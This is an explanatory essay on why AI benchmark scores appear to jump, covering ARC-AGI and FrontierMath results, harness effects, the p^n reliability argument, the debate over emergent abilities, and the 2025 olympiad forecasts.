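Scores on single benchmarks have jumped much more sharply. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems in FrontierMath, while no earlier model had solved more than about 2%. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, o1 had scored about 32% at best. ARC Prize measured 75.7% for o3, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much compute.

Some of this gain was specific to the conditions of the tests. OpenAI had trained o3 on most of ARC-AGI-1's public practice puzzles. It had also funded FrontierMath and had access to many of the problems. In April 2025 it released a different version of o3, which scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it on FrontierMath. On the ECI, that version was only about a point above the trend line for reasoning models.

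Scores on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently a system learns to handle unfamiliar interactive environments, rose even faster. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, the best score was 0.5%. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 easily took the lead in July, and ARC Prize scored it at 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Over the same six months, the ECI record rose from about 159 to 166, almost exactly its usual pace.

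On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with another harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context. The model was the same in both tests, so the additional 37 points came from the harness. A graph that combined the two results could show a 37-point jump on a single day.

Scores on FrontierMath's hardest tier also rose quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June 2026, while Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% at the start of the year. Epoch AI corrected many of the problems in between, so the two scores may not be comparable. On the ECI, the two models are 12.5 points apart, which is less than a year's progress at the current rate.

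Whether a result counts as a jump can also depend on the curve fitted to earlier results. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI systems can complete freelance projects, such as architectural drawings or video animations, from start to finish. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reports that the best result rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and 17.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. The 41.3% result was about a year ahead of a straight line through the October and July results, but almost exactly on schedule for an exponential curve through them.

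New models also improve more on some benchmarks than on others. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a simulated robotics test, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1. On a coding test, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 56.3%. Someone choosing from dozens of benchmarks will often find one on which the latest model has made a very large jump.

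### How smooth gains make sharp scores

Many tasks require a long series of correct steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and cannot correct mistakes, it completes all n steps with probability p^n. The table shows this probability for a task with 20 steps.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 85% | 3.9% |
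| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

If a task has 20 independent steps that must all succeed, raising the reliability of each step from 80% to 90% makes success about ten times as likely, from 1.2% to 12%. Most of the rise in percentage points comes after reliability passes 90%. A developer who tests a model only before and after such improvements will see what looks like a new ability.

The equation behind the Rosetta Stone scale gives similar results even if tasks have only one step. To go from 10% to 90% on a benchmark with slope α, a model's capability has to rise by 4.4/α. If capability rises by 0.55 units a year, that takes eight years with a slope of 1 but only one year with a slope of 8. A benchmark whose tasks are almost equally difficult has a steep slope, so scores will stay near zero for a long time and then rise abruptly, even if models improve at a constant rate.

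This probably can't explain all of the rise on ARC-AGI-3. For the score to go from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months of ordinary progress, the slope would have to be about 21. Either the tasks are unusually uniform, or models improved much faster at this kind of task than in general. The second explanation is plausible, since developers can train for a prominent benchmark once it is public.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

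Researchers were already debating sudden jumps in benchmark scores before reasoning models appeared. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it, large models have it, and its appearance could not be predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. For example, GPT-3 models could hardly add three-digit numbers until their training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, after which their accuracy rose steeply. The paper listed dozens of such abilities.

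Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the sudden jumps often came from the scoring. An addition problem usually counts as correct only if every digit is right, so a model that gets each digit right with probability p scores about p^n on n-digit answers. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved smoothly. They found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing or nearly so. They also made ordinary image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

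Wei answered that the strict score is often the one that matters, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. He is right, but his point is about usefulness, while Schaeffer and colleagues mainly asked whether the underlying change was abrupt and whether it was predictable.

Later work supports parts of both positions. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that performance on some tests stayed at the level of guessing until a model's pre-training loss fell below a certain value. This happened even with smoother scores, so the scoring rule can't be the whole explanation. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell and colleagues, 2024) showed that training small models on a task makes the ability appear at a smaller scale. In some cases, this made it possible to predict the scale at which models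 would acquire the ability without such training, even when that took up to about four times the compute of the largest model tested.

All of these studies plot performance against a model's size, compute or loss rather than time. An ability that appears sharply at a certain scale can still arrive gradually if developers increase their budgets in small steps and different companies reach that scale at different times. It will seem sudden if the next model uses a hundred times as much compute as the last.

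### The olympiad forecasts

After their 2021 debate, Christiano and Yudkowsky each estimated the chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano, who expected gradual progress, put it at about 8%, while Yudkowsky put it at more than 16%.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. Olympiad officials graded DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI hired former medalists to grade its model's answers.

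Yudkowsky gave the outcome at least twice the probability that Christiano did, so someone who had thought the two equally reliable on this question should now favor Yudkowsky by about two to one. This is modest evidence, and it is more about how fast AI would improve at math than about whether it would improve in jumps.

The olympiad record also has an intermediate result from 2024, when DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 points, one short of that year's gold threshold. People had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days. The 2025 models worked in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. This was a large practical improvement in a year, but the score rose by only seven points.

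A forecast can also fail because the forecaster chose the wrong trend or had too little data. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* follows up on an earlier forecast by the same researchers, who had used results up to April 2026 to predict how long a task models could complete without writing out their reasoning. Their median forecast was that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The paper estimates that GPT-6 Astra reached 15 to 40 minutes in 2026, about three years ahead of the forecast. The estimate is loose because Astra solved almost every task in the collection. Without measurements of the models between April and September, nobody can tell whether the horizon jumped or had been growing faster than the researchers thought.
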